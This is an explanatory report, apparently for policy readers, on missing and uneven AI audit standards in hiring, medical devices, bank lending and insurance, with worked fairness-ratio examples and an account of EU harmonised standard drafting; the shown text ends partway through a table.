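# Gaps in AI auditing standards across uses, and what they mean for government evaluators

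## What an AI audit is and what a standard for it must settle

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, done to hold someone to account. Auditors examine software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers, reads medical scans or helps officials decide who receives a benefit. Some public bodies audit AI themselves, and others have to judge audits that somebody else performed and paid for. Both kinds of work depend on an audit standard, an agreed document that sets out how to audit, which criteria to use, who may audit and how to report the results.

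For most everyday uses of AI, no such document is complete. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, called the shortage of agreed technical standards a barrier to checking AI systems. It cited the accounting firm PwC, which had pointed out that without an accepted body of standards, readers can't tell from the word "audit" what the auditor examined, how thoroughly, or with what qualifications.

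In a hypothetical case, a recruitment platform sells employers a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and ranks them. Recruiters interview people from the top of the list, and someone asks for an audit of the tool.

### Audit, evaluation, impact assessment and certificate

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general guide to auditing from the International Organization for Standardization, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and determining how far it meets the audit criteria. An audit criterion is a stated requirement or threshold that the auditor judges the findings against. For the ranking tool, a criterion might be that women reach the interview list at no less than four fifths of the rate for men. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification, adds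 that someone has to set the requirements before the audit begins, a condition that matters a good deal for AI.

An evaluation is narrower. It tests or measures how the system behaves. The platform's engineers might feed the tool 10,000 old applications and compute how often it ranks a qualified person in the top tenth. This measures the tool's performance but doesn't determine whether it is good enough. An auditor can use the result as evidence and compare it with a criterion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models, also treats evaluation as one ingredient of an audit, though it applies the term to organisations as well as systems. The other ingredient is verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as the platform's claim that the tool never receives applicants'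 names.

An employer considering buying the tool might write an impact assessment describing who could be harmed, how badly, and what the employer will do about it. Organisations usually do these forward-looking assessments themselves, and there is no pass or fail result. One advocacy group told NTIA that without measurable standards, such assessments risk giving little more than an appearance of accountability.

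A certificate is a statement by an independent body that something meets specified requirements, so the reader needs to know what was certified. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard that companies certify against, is a management-system standard, which means it concerns an organisation's policies and processes. The platform could hold that certificate even if no outsider had ever compared the tool's rankings of women and men. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically bring compliance with the EU's AI Act.

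Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), the international standard for accountants who check things other than accounts, defines two levels. For "reasonable" assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. "Limited" assurance takes less work, and the practitioner reports only whether anything turned up that suggests a material error. Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

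### Seven matters a standard has to settle

According to ISO's guide, auditors working independently should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. For that to happen with the ranking tool, a standard has to settle which systems it covers, the criteria, the evidence and access the auditor gets, the measurement method, the passing threshold, who may audit, and what the auditor reports to whom.

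Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job. An automatic filter removes everyone with a long gap in their employment history, which leaves 350 women and 450 men. The tool then ranks those 800 people. The impact ratio below is the women's selection rate divided by the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio under 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

| What the auditor measures | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
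|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only, top 200 | 84 of 350 (24.0%) | 116 of 450 (25.8%) | 0.93 |
| Filter and ranking, top 200 | 84 of 500 (16.8%) | 116 of 500 (23.2%) | 0.72 |
| Ranking only, top 50 | 17 of 350 (4.9%) | 33 of 450 (7.3%) | 0.66 |

The first two rows describe the same applicants and the same shortlist. An auditor who takes "the tool" to mean the ranking model correctly reports 0.93, and one who also counts the filter correctly reports 0.72. Real systems have many more parts that an audit could include or leave out. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment AI, splits the process into eight stages, from interpreting the employer's request to the eventual outcome, and notes that even a perfect ranker cannot select a qualified candidate whom an earlier stage failed to retrieve. Auditors blur the boundary between model and system in practice. *A Chain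 Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) found that an audit of skin-cancer classifiers was presented as covering systems but measured only the models inside them.

A standard must also settle what the tool should be good at. One auditor may check whether women and men advance at similar rates, and another whether the top-ranked applicants go on to do the job well. A tool that ranked applicants at random would pass the first check, given enough applicants, and fail the second. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model and found that they assessed 33 qualities in total, about seven per document. The review selected documents concerned with how systems fit together and left out ISO's own standards, so the count does not describe the whole field, but it gives an idea of how many qualities an auditor can choose from when nobody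 has fixed the criteria.

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on access. With the employer's logs, an auditor can see what happened to real applicants. With only a public interface, the auditor has to submit invented CVs and compare their scores, and may never detect the filter. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found that audit outcomes depend on the model, the level of access and the statistical procedure, and that audits of systems close to the permitted disparity may run out of budget before reaching a verdict. Even full logs can mislead an auditor if they record past recruiters' prejudices as fact. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an analysis of age discrimination in hiring in which classifiers looked unbiased on the usual measures but showed an absolute disparity of 10% once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

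The result in the third row of the table depends on the auditor's method. Recruiters decide how far down the list to read, so the auditor has to pick a cut-off. The same ranking scores 0.93 at the top 200 and 0.66 at the top 50. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), a study of ethnic bias in ChatGPT's scoring of job applicants, therefore ran its analysis at every cut-off from 1 to 100. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) applies the idea more broadly in a "multiverse analysis", which repeats a fairness calculation under every plausible combination of analysts' choices and reports the spread of results.

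Few auditors would think to write down some of these choices, such as the numerical precision at which a model runs. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran a language model on public records to classify people as employed or not, first at full precision and then in a less precise format of the kind companies use to save computing costs. The less precise version selected 54% of people, compared with 45% at full precision. The gap between the sexes' selection rates fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, which changed a fail to a pass under a tolerance of 0.05. But no verdict under the four-fifths rule changed in any of their runs, and every pass-fail verdict that did change was so close to the threshold that sampling error alone could explain the change. A standard could address this with little effort by requiring auditors to test the version employers use and state the uncertainty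 in their results.

Even auditors who agree on the figures can disagree about what counts as passing. The tool that put 17 women and 33 men in its top 50 fails the four-fifths rule but does not fail a conventional significance test, because a gap at least that large would arise by luck about 15% of the time if sex made no difference to the ranking. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, ask whether a system passes at 50%, 80% or 81%, and nobody has a general answer. NTIA observes that many technical standards offer ways to measure a risk but don't set a level at which it becomes unacceptable, so complying with them cannot show that anyone has managed the risk acceptably. There is a decent reason to leave the level open, since a single number for all employers would be wrong for some of them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing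 for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a bias threshold tuned on one set of data transferred poorly to another, and recommends setting it afresh for each deployment. But when a standard leaves the number open, the auditor chooses it, or the client who pays the auditor does.

Who performs an audit can change its results even when everyone involved is honest. An engineer at the platform knows about the employment-gap filter and may think it reasonable, while an outside statistician would object to it if told about it. ISO/IEC's vocabulary separates first-party work by the provider, second-party work by someone with a user's interest in the product, and third-party work by someone with neither tie. ISO's guide applies the word "audit" to all three. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies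 rarely share the results. Fewer than half of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed used the term "auditor", and most of those did not state the auditor's position or qualifications.

Finally, a standard must settle what the audit report contains and who sees it. Two auditors might both have all three ratios from the table. One gives the full set to the employer in confidence, while the other, under a duty to publish "the impact ratio", posts only 0.93 on a website. What applicants and regulators know about the tool then depends on which auditor reported on it. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, its level of assurance, its reasoning, and the conditions under which its conclusion stays valid, with a full version for the company's board and a redacted one for outsiders.

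ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, tells accountants that a law is probably too vague to audit against if it would allow two materially different accounts of the same subject to count as properly prepared. A bare duty to "audit the tool for bias" fails this test, since the table's 0.93, 0.72 and 0.66 would all comply. ICAEW's remedy is for the organisation's management to write down how it has interpreted the law, and for the auditor to use that document as part of the criteria. This is workable, but it means the company under audit writes some of the criteria it is judged against.

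### How financial auditing divides the work

Auditors of company accounts have much less of this to decide for themselves, because three sets of arrangements that grew up over decades do it for them. Reporting rules, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards, fix what a company must count and how. They supply the criteria. Auditing rules, such as the International Standards on Auditing, govern how the auditor gathers evidence and words an opinion. Inspectors then check the auditors: in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, examines the files of firms that audit listed companies. (It also writes the auditing rules for those firms, so the second and third functions share a roof there, while the reporting rules come from elsewhere.)

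For the ranking tool, the middle layer is more developed than the other two. An accountant could already take on the job under IAASB's rules, which include requirements for evidence, independence and reporting. Those rules presuppose suitable criteria, which ICAEW's guidance says must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. But no counterpart to the financial reporting standards specifies which applicants to count or what ratio is acceptable in every hiring market. Inspection of AI auditors remains mostly a proposal, and Brundage and colleagues are among those who want a body to carry it out.

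Financial auditing is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests. Accountants have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while the auditor's mandate is more limited. Agreed criteria make it possible to say that an auditor made a mistake, but they do not make the auditor investigate more thoroughly.

### Four kinds of public evaluator

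A public evaluator is any government body that tests AI, audits it, or reviews other people's audits of it. The standard vocabularies classify these bodies differently. ISO's guide counts audits by government agencies as third-party work, whereas ISO/IEC's lists regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, which has a user's interest in the product. Public evaluators also differ enough from one another that a standard written for one may be of little use to another.

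An enforcement agency, such as the New York City department that enforces the city's law on bias audits of hiring tools, has to prove that somebody broke a rule. It needs a definition of covered systems clear enough to show which employers must have an audit, and duties specific enough that a lawyer can show which required figure is missing. A simple measure of fairness that the agency can defend at a hearing is more useful to it than a subtle one. It also needs employers and auditors to keep records that it can inspect when someone complains.

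The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, so their providers must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, before selling them. Once the tools are on the market, national bodies called market surveillance authorities check them. If the provider followed a harmonised standard, a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. An official who suspects that a hiring tool doesn't comply therefore needs test methods precise enough to repeat, and technical documents that show which version the provider tested.

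A supreme audit institution, the independent auditor of a country's government, would encounter the tool if a ministry used it to recruit civil servants. Its auditors report to parliament on whether the ministry acted lawfully and spent money sensibly, so their criteria must cover the software, the purchase, the staff who rely on the scores and the remedies open to rejected applicants. The ministry must not be able to dismiss those criteria as the auditors' personal preferences. Because the platform is a private company, the auditors also need rights of access to the supplier, which usually exist only if someone wrote them into the contract.

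Government laboratories measure how AI systems perform. Since 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested the accuracy of commercial face-recognition software and published the results, including differences by race and gender. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test advanced models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. A laboratory needs a shared procedure, test data that developers have not trained on, and enough access to run the system properly. It can publish a good measurement without setting a pass mark, and leave a legislature or purchasing department to decide what error rate is tolerable.

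## Finding the standard that applies to a given use

A government evaluator judging an AI system, or someone else's audit of one, first needs to know which document applies. General standards fit any organisation, and some sectors have their own rules. The more specific a document is to the product, the less the evaluator has to work out.

### Standards that fit any organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls in areas such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The organisation decides which controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest. A certifier can then check these arrangements, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC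 42006, sets requirements for certifiers.

One of the testing controls requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its systems, and to specify the criteria. The standard doesn't supply those criteria, which is the main reason a certificate reveals so little about a particular product. Suppose two companies sell software for spotting fraudulent benefit claims. The first decides that up to 40% of its fraud flags may be wrong, measures 35%, and files the result. The second sets its limit at 5%, measures 6%, and doesn't follow up. A certifier would find no fault with the first company but could record a nonconformity against the second, even though the second company's software wrongly accuses far fewer people.

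Davis and colleagues explain that aviation auditors test evidence at the same level as the fault they are worried about, so a fault in how a whole system behaves calls for a test of the whole system. By this sensible rule, evidence about management supports only conclusions about management. That evidence still has some value, since a company with nobody in charge of monitoring is unlikely to notice when a good system gets worse. An evaluator given a certificate can ask which parts of the company it covers, then ask for the test results, limits and incident records that the certified process should have produced.

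ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is a guide to impact assessments. It covers when to carry one out, who should take part, and how to record the system's purpose, foreseeable misuse, data, and likely benefits and harms. It is only advice, so nobody can certify against it, but it is a decent checklist of documents to request.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is also voluntary. It sorts the work into four functions: "govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents what it found. NIST expressly left users of the framework to decide how much risk to tolerate. A companion document from July 2024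 applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and describes twelve risks that it creates or worsens. In Europe, the standards bodies are writing a separate process standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act.

An evaluator using only these documents could establish that a company had considered the right subjects, but would need rules specific to the product's use to decide whether the product is good enough.

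### Medical devices

Medicine has the most complete arrangements of the three sectors discussed here, because a regulator examines the product itself before anyone sells it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for software whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress removed some software from the agency's authority in 2016, including administrative tools and certain decision aids whose reasoning a clinician can check independently.

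Most makers of AI medical devices have to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. A device with no such predecessor needs a different review. In both cases, FDA staff judge evidence that the maker supplies. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommended that makers explain how the model works, where the training and test data came from, how performance varies across patient groups, what the user sees, and how they will monitor the device after sale.

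The accuracy threshold for a device depends on the product and its purpose. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Before testing it on 900 patients in primary care clinics, its maker set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). It reached 87.2% and 90.7%. A tool that only moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue could reasonably have different targets, because the radiologist will still read every scan.

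The FDA also has a procedure for software that changes after approval. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a maker can instead include a "predetermined change control plan" with the original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and the possible effects on patients. For example, the maker of an eye-screening tool could retrain it for a new camera and release it without going back to the FDA, provided the approved plan covers that change and the retrained version passes the plan's tests. If the retrained version fails, the old one stays in use. A change that gives the device a new medical purpose needs its own review.

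Generative AI falls under the same law when its maker gives it a medical purpose, but the procedure suits it less well because a system that writes free text can make errors that no test set was designed to catch. A retinal test, by contrast, has a short list of possible answers, and a panel of experts can say which is right. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative devices.

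FDA review is also limited to the product. It doesn't establish that the nurses in a particular hospital understand the warnings, or that the hospital's record system sends the right data, so a public body that audits the hospital has to examine those things separately.

### Bank lending

A US bank can build a model to decide who gets a loan and use it without a regulator's prior approval. The bank checks the model itself, and examiners later review how it did so. The current criteria are in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on April 17, 2026. It replaced guidance that had shaped bank practice since 2011.

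The guidance describes three parts of validation: assessing whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense; comparing its outputs with what happened, such as predicted with actual defaults; and continuing to monitor the model, because customers, products and markets change. Validation generally comes before first use, although a bank with an urgent business need may start early if it compensates with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The people who challenge the model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

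The Federal Reserve lets each bank set its own performance thresholds and says what to consider when a model breaches them, such as recalibrating or rebuilding it. It also treats a new use as a source of risk in itself, since even a sound and accurate model can be dangerous when misapplied.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, giving as examples financial losses, misstated accounts and poor management decisions. Under this definition, a model that wrongly turns away thousands of reliable borrowers matters mainly because the bank could lose business or face legal trouble. Other laws protect applicants, chiefly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending and entitles people to the specific reasons for a refusal. A model can pass an examination under the guidance and fail one under these laws, or the reverse, so an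 evaluator interested in borrowers should not rely on the guidance alone.

The guidance has little legal force of its own. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is chiefly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When the OCC adopted it in *Model Risk Management* (2026), it also rescinded older documents, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which was written specifically for the use discussed here.

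The April guidance does not cover generative AI or "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal, because the agencies considered both too new and fast-changing. Seven months later the OCC published a separate framework for them. The words "Super Intelligence" in its title mean artificial intelligence, which they replaced in official use following an executive order of autumn 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin announcing the framework, describes it as support for examiners who evaluate banks' everyday use of the technology.

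The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human oversight, testing and vendor risk. OCC (2026) grades systems more by the consequences of failure and their freedom to act than by their technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the April guidance, which excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. The same payment agent could therefore fall outside that guidance and still be among the riskier systems under the framework.

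According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use before deployment and after material changes, and may adjust how often it validates models that a vendor updates continuously. Both steps are optional because the OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks. An examiner can use the framework to choose questions but can't cite it as a rule that a bank broke.

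About 79% of US banks answer to state supervisors as well, and the supervisors' umbrella group has given them their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, September 2026).

### Insurance

US states regulate insurance, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates them but cannot bind them. Its members have been developing a common tool, now called the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, for examiners who look at insurers' AI. The tool addresses both harm to consumers and damage to an insurer's financial soundness, so its purpose is wider than that of the banks' model guidance.

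The 2025 drafts, under an earlier name, contained questions about how much AI an insurer used, how it governed that use, how its high-risk systems worked, and what data they relied on. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* lists matters regulators were looking at by August 2026, including validation procedures, performance monitoring, change histories, and whether the company could explain an AI-generated outcome. These are all questions for an insurer to answer, and they don't include an error rate at which it fails.

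Twelve states began trying the tool in March 2026. Some built it into examinations they had already planned, while others sent it out as a separate questionnaire, according to the minutes of NAIC's August working group meeting (NAIC, 2026). Each state could change the questions or add to them. That flexibility makes sense in a pilot meant to improve the questions, but answers from two states may not be comparable as a result. In *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the later revisions, NAIC staff stressed that the tool supplements existing examination handbooks, which guide the decision about which companies receive the questions. After two rounds of public comment, the regulators aimed to adopt a final version at their Fall National Meeting.

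The tool's reach depends on what counts as AI. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association had broadened the pilot. In July, the association's working group heard from actuaries about generalised linear models, regression formulas that insurers have used for pricing for decades. If these formulas count as AI, the tool covers much of ordinary insurance pricing. If they don't, an insurer could avoid its questions by using an older technique that treats the same customers in much the same way.

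The definition in the association's 2023 model bulletin covers generative AI, including systems that produce text and images. The August minutes record a presentation in which Edin Imsirovic of the credit-rating agency AM Best told the regulators to examine generative AI differently from predictive models. With a predictive model, he said, they should look for cases where monitoring led the company to act, such as by limiting the model's use. With generative AI, he said they should find out whether the company tests again after a vendor's update. For agents, he said they need evidence of tested permissions, logs, and a way to stop or reverse an action. No regulator adopted this advice as a rule.

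Imsirovic also gave an example of how requiring a new review only when the model changes could miss new risks. When Britain's AI Security Institute gave advanced models ten times the computing budget in simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by 59% without retraining. An insurer could similarly change the risk considerably by giving its claims agent more time, better tools or wider permissions, without changing the model version. On the evidence insurers can show, he said that most of what he heard about governance came in conversation, and that companies' most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop.

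Individual states have gone further than the common tool. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* noted that some had written their own rules while the NAIC avoided prescribing any, and that a separate body of state legislators was drafting a model act. For example, a draft rule that Colorado published for life insurers in 2023 would have triggered further testing if approval rates for racial groups differed by a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on December 4 that, besides ongoing testing, Connecticut's proposal would also require insurers to keep mechanisms for halting unauthorised AI actions.

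### Six uses side by side

The table compares these three sectors on the seven matters an audit standard has to settle. It also covers New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools, ASB 018 (a US standard for validating software that interprets mixed DNA samples), and the EU's Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit.

| Use | Systems covered | Criteria | Evidence and access | Method | Threshold | Who examines | Who gets the result |
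|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Software with a medical purpose, with exceptions | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use | Maker's submission | Depends on the device | Depends on the device | FDA staff | Maker; public summary |
| Bank lending, US | Statistical models; separate framework for generative AI and agents | Sound model management; fair-lending law applies separately | Bank's records; vendor may withhold code | Bank chooses | Bank sets its own | Bank's validators, then bank examiners | Bank, in confidence |
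| Insurance, US | Insurers' AI, with the boundary still moving | Governance, consumer outcomes, financial soundness | Insurer's answers and documents | Insurer describes its own | No common figure | State insurance departments | The department |
| Hiring, New York City | Tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race or ethnicity | Historical data, or test data if too little exists | Impact ratio | None | Independent auditor | Public, through a summary |
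| DNA software, US | Software that weighs mixed DNA evidence | Validation requirements in ASB 018 | Tests on samples of known origin | Laboratory designs its studies | Laboratory sets limits of use | Developer and laboratory | Laboratory; courts may see it |
| Online platforms, EU | Very large platforms and search engines | Duties in the Digital Services Act | Platform's data, staff and premises | Auditor chooses | Auditor's judgement | Independent audit firm | Platform, regulators, then the public |

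The threshold column has the fewest firm entries. In medicine, a regulator at least judges whether the figure is adequate before sale. In lending, the organisation being examined sets the threshold itself. New York's law gives an exact formula for the required ratio but no pass mark, so even when an auditor calculates the ratio correctly, nobody can say whether the tool passed.

### One score in three uses

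Suppose a data company builds a statistical model from payment histories, changes of address and shopping records, and sells the resulting score as a measure of how likely people are to let a commitment lapse. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, launched a similar score in 2011 that estimated how likely patients were to take their medicine as prescribed.

A bank, a life insurer and a clinic each run the model on 10,000 people, half of them Black and half white. Each time, the model marks 1,000 people as high risk, 650 of them Black and 350 white. The example assumes that 500 people in each set of 10,000 default, make an early claim or stop taking their medicine, respectively, and that the model marked 200 of those 500.

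The bank refuses everyone the model marks. Of the 9,000 people it accepts, 300 default (3.3%), compared with 5% if it had lent to everybody. It also refuses 800 people who would have repaid, but it can't observe this directly because they never receive loans. An examiner who follows the Federal Reserve would ask who validated the vendor's model, and how the bank checks its predictions when it sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. A fair-lending lawyer would ask about the approval rates, which are 87% for Black applicants and 93% for white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The lawyer would also ask what reason the bank gave the people it refused, because "a high lapse score" doesn't explain much about why they were refused.

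The life insurer declines the same number of people, with the same approval rates. Under Colorado's 2023 draft, the gap of six percentage points would have led to further testing, even though the ratio of 0.94 looks acceptable. The insurer would probably reply that the people it declined were six times as likely to make an early claim (20% against 3.3%). This is a serious argument in insurance, where regulators have traditionally accepted differences that reflect expected costs. To assess it, the examiner needs the claims data as well as the approval rates, and must check whether the score predicts claims or is merely a proxy for race.

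At the clinic, a nurse phones every patient the model marks and offers help. The score finds only 200 of the 500 patients who will stop taking their medicine, a sensitivity of 40%. That would be far too low for a diagnostic device like IDx-DR, but it may be acceptable for a list of phone calls, since a needless call does little harm. Whether the FDA regulates the score depends on what its maker claims. A reminder service probably counts as administrative. If the maker advertised the score as a guide to which patients should switch to injections, it could expect the FDA to treat the score as a device, because that use informs treatment decisions.

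A mark from the model means refusal at the bank but help at the clinic, so the fairness calculation reverses too. The clinic offers a call to 13% of its Black patients and 7% of its white patients, so white patients now have the lower rate and the ratio is 0.54. The model and its output are the same as when the bank used them, but the ratio has gone from a clear pass to a clear fail under the four-fifths rule, with a different group at a disadvantage. An evaluator would have to find out whether white patients needed fewer calls or whether the model was missing some who needed one.

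### What the research literature offers

An evaluator who can't find an official method may look for one in published research. Davis and colleagues give the best overview of that research, at least for audits concerned with how the parts of a system fit together. In November 2024 they searched six databases for documents in which a term for AI appeared within three words of "audit" or a related word, and they added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After they removed duplicates and retracted papers, three reviewers screened the titles and abstracts, and two votes decided whether a document was read in full. The reviewers agreed on 82% of the first 50 documents. Only 58 documents in total concerned an audit of an AI system and looked beyond the model itself.

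The reviewers found more than 28 approaches in those 58 documents, including protocols, scorecards, simulations and software plug-ins, aimed at the 33 qualities mentioned earlier. About two thirds of the documents (65.5% in the results section, over 66% in the discussion) set out a concept or proposal instead of applying an existing method. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Healthcare accounted for 34.5% of the documents, hiring for 12.1% and finance for 5.2%.

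The number of approaches is weaker evidence of disorder than it looks. Researchers get published for inventing methods and seldom for reusing existing ones, so any new field will produce a long list. The review's search also ended before the bank and insurance documents of 2026 appeared. The share of untried proposals matters more to a government evaluator, because when nobody has applied a method, there is no information about how long it takes, what access it requires or whether two auditors would get the same answer.

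The review is more immediately useful for its account of where faults arise. They can occur between the components of one system, as when a data transfer garbles a patient's record, between a system and the people who work with it, or between one AI system and another that uses its output. In one of the review's examples, a commercial language model summarises patients' records for a second model, which predicts clinical risk. A bank could similarly use a language model to summarise an applicant's accounts for a conventional credit model. The April guidance would then cover the credit model but not the language model that supplies its input. If an error in the summary led to a refusal, an examiner who followed only the guidance might validate the credit model and find nothing wrong with it.

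Auditors sometimes have to draw such boundaries. Those who audited the hiring platform Pymetrics examined a single product and excluded its connections with other tools because they lacked access. Nearly three quarters of the audits in the review were internal, and Davis and colleagues suggest this may be because insiders have access to datasets, model parameters and the like. They cite medical devices as a counterexample, where regulators get full access to the systems under an international programme of shared audits.

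### Which differences the uses justify

Some of the variation in the table is justified. A patient can lose their sight if a tool misses an eye disease, while a needless phone call takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, so the two tools need different error limits. The available evidence also differs. Specialists can grade the retinal photographs that a screening tool examined, including those of patients it cleared, but a bank can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The best time to check a tool differs too. A device maker sells one product to many clinics, so a single check before sale means the clinics don't each have to repeat it. A bank uses its model on its own customers, whose finances shift with the economy, so continuous monitoring is more useful than a one-off approval.

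An evaluator can find the differences that come from uncoordinated rule-making by comparing the same use under different regulators. For example, two banks of the same size might use the same credit model, one under a national charter and the other under a state charter. Their examiners may ask different questions and use different risk tiers, although the borrowers face the same risks. An insurer that sells the same policy in two of the pilot states could fill out two versions of the same tool, and then face Connecticut's testing proposal in a third state. These differences come from the division of powers between American governments and from agencies writing rules at different times, not from the way insurance works.

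The three banking agencies had a fair reason to leave generative AI out of their joint April guidance, since methods for validating a model that predicts defaults don't transfer easily to one that writes letters. But only one of the three issued the November framework.

Letting regulators experiment has some benefit. If twelve states try different questions, they can discover which ones produce useful answers, and a single national form adopted in 2023 would have included little about agents. The benefit depends on somebody comparing the results afterwards. The insurance commissioners are at least trying to do that, through near-weekly meetings of the pilot states and a survey of the companies.

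The documents also overlap more than their number suggests. The OCC told its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and Imsirovic gave insurance regulators much the same advice. Examiners in both sectors look for a system's purpose, its data, its tests, the changes since those tests, and the person who can stop it. A bank and an insurer could keep nearly identical files on those points, and agencies could agree on a format without first agreeing on what counts as an acceptable error. They may never need to agree on acceptable error across credit and insurance models, but two examiners looking at the same credit model would need a good reason to apply different limits.

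## Writing a standard and why it takes years

The European Union is trying to write one set of standards for every use of AI that its AI Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. The Act requires providers to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asked for those standards in May 2023. By early December 2026 it had cited only one in the EU's Official Journal, which covers how a provider organises its work. An official who checks a hiring tool therefore still has no harmonised method for testing its accuracy or bias.

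### From request to citation

The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. These are two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, does the drafting.

The work starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision that lists the legal requirements the standards must cover. The European Commission issued the first one on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, and in 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a version that matched the final law. The Commission's public guide to the standards lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality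 management and conformity assessment.

National bodies appoint experts, who draft the texts in working groups. Seven Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not vote or write any of the text. Once a group agrees on a draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and outsiders can comment. The group then works through the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text.

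After a standard is published, the European Commission uses a checklist to review it against the law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. From that day the burden of proof shifts, and an authority that doubts a product made to the standard has to show that the product breaks the law.

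The table traces EN 18286, the quality management standard, which was the first to complete the process. Smith, a specialist in AI standards, reported that the whole set of standards was due by August 2025, so the steps before publication had to be finished by then.

| Step | Planned | Reached for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | Before the Act's adoption | 22 May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
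| Working group agrees on a draft | Before August 2025 | 14 October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | Before August 2025 | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
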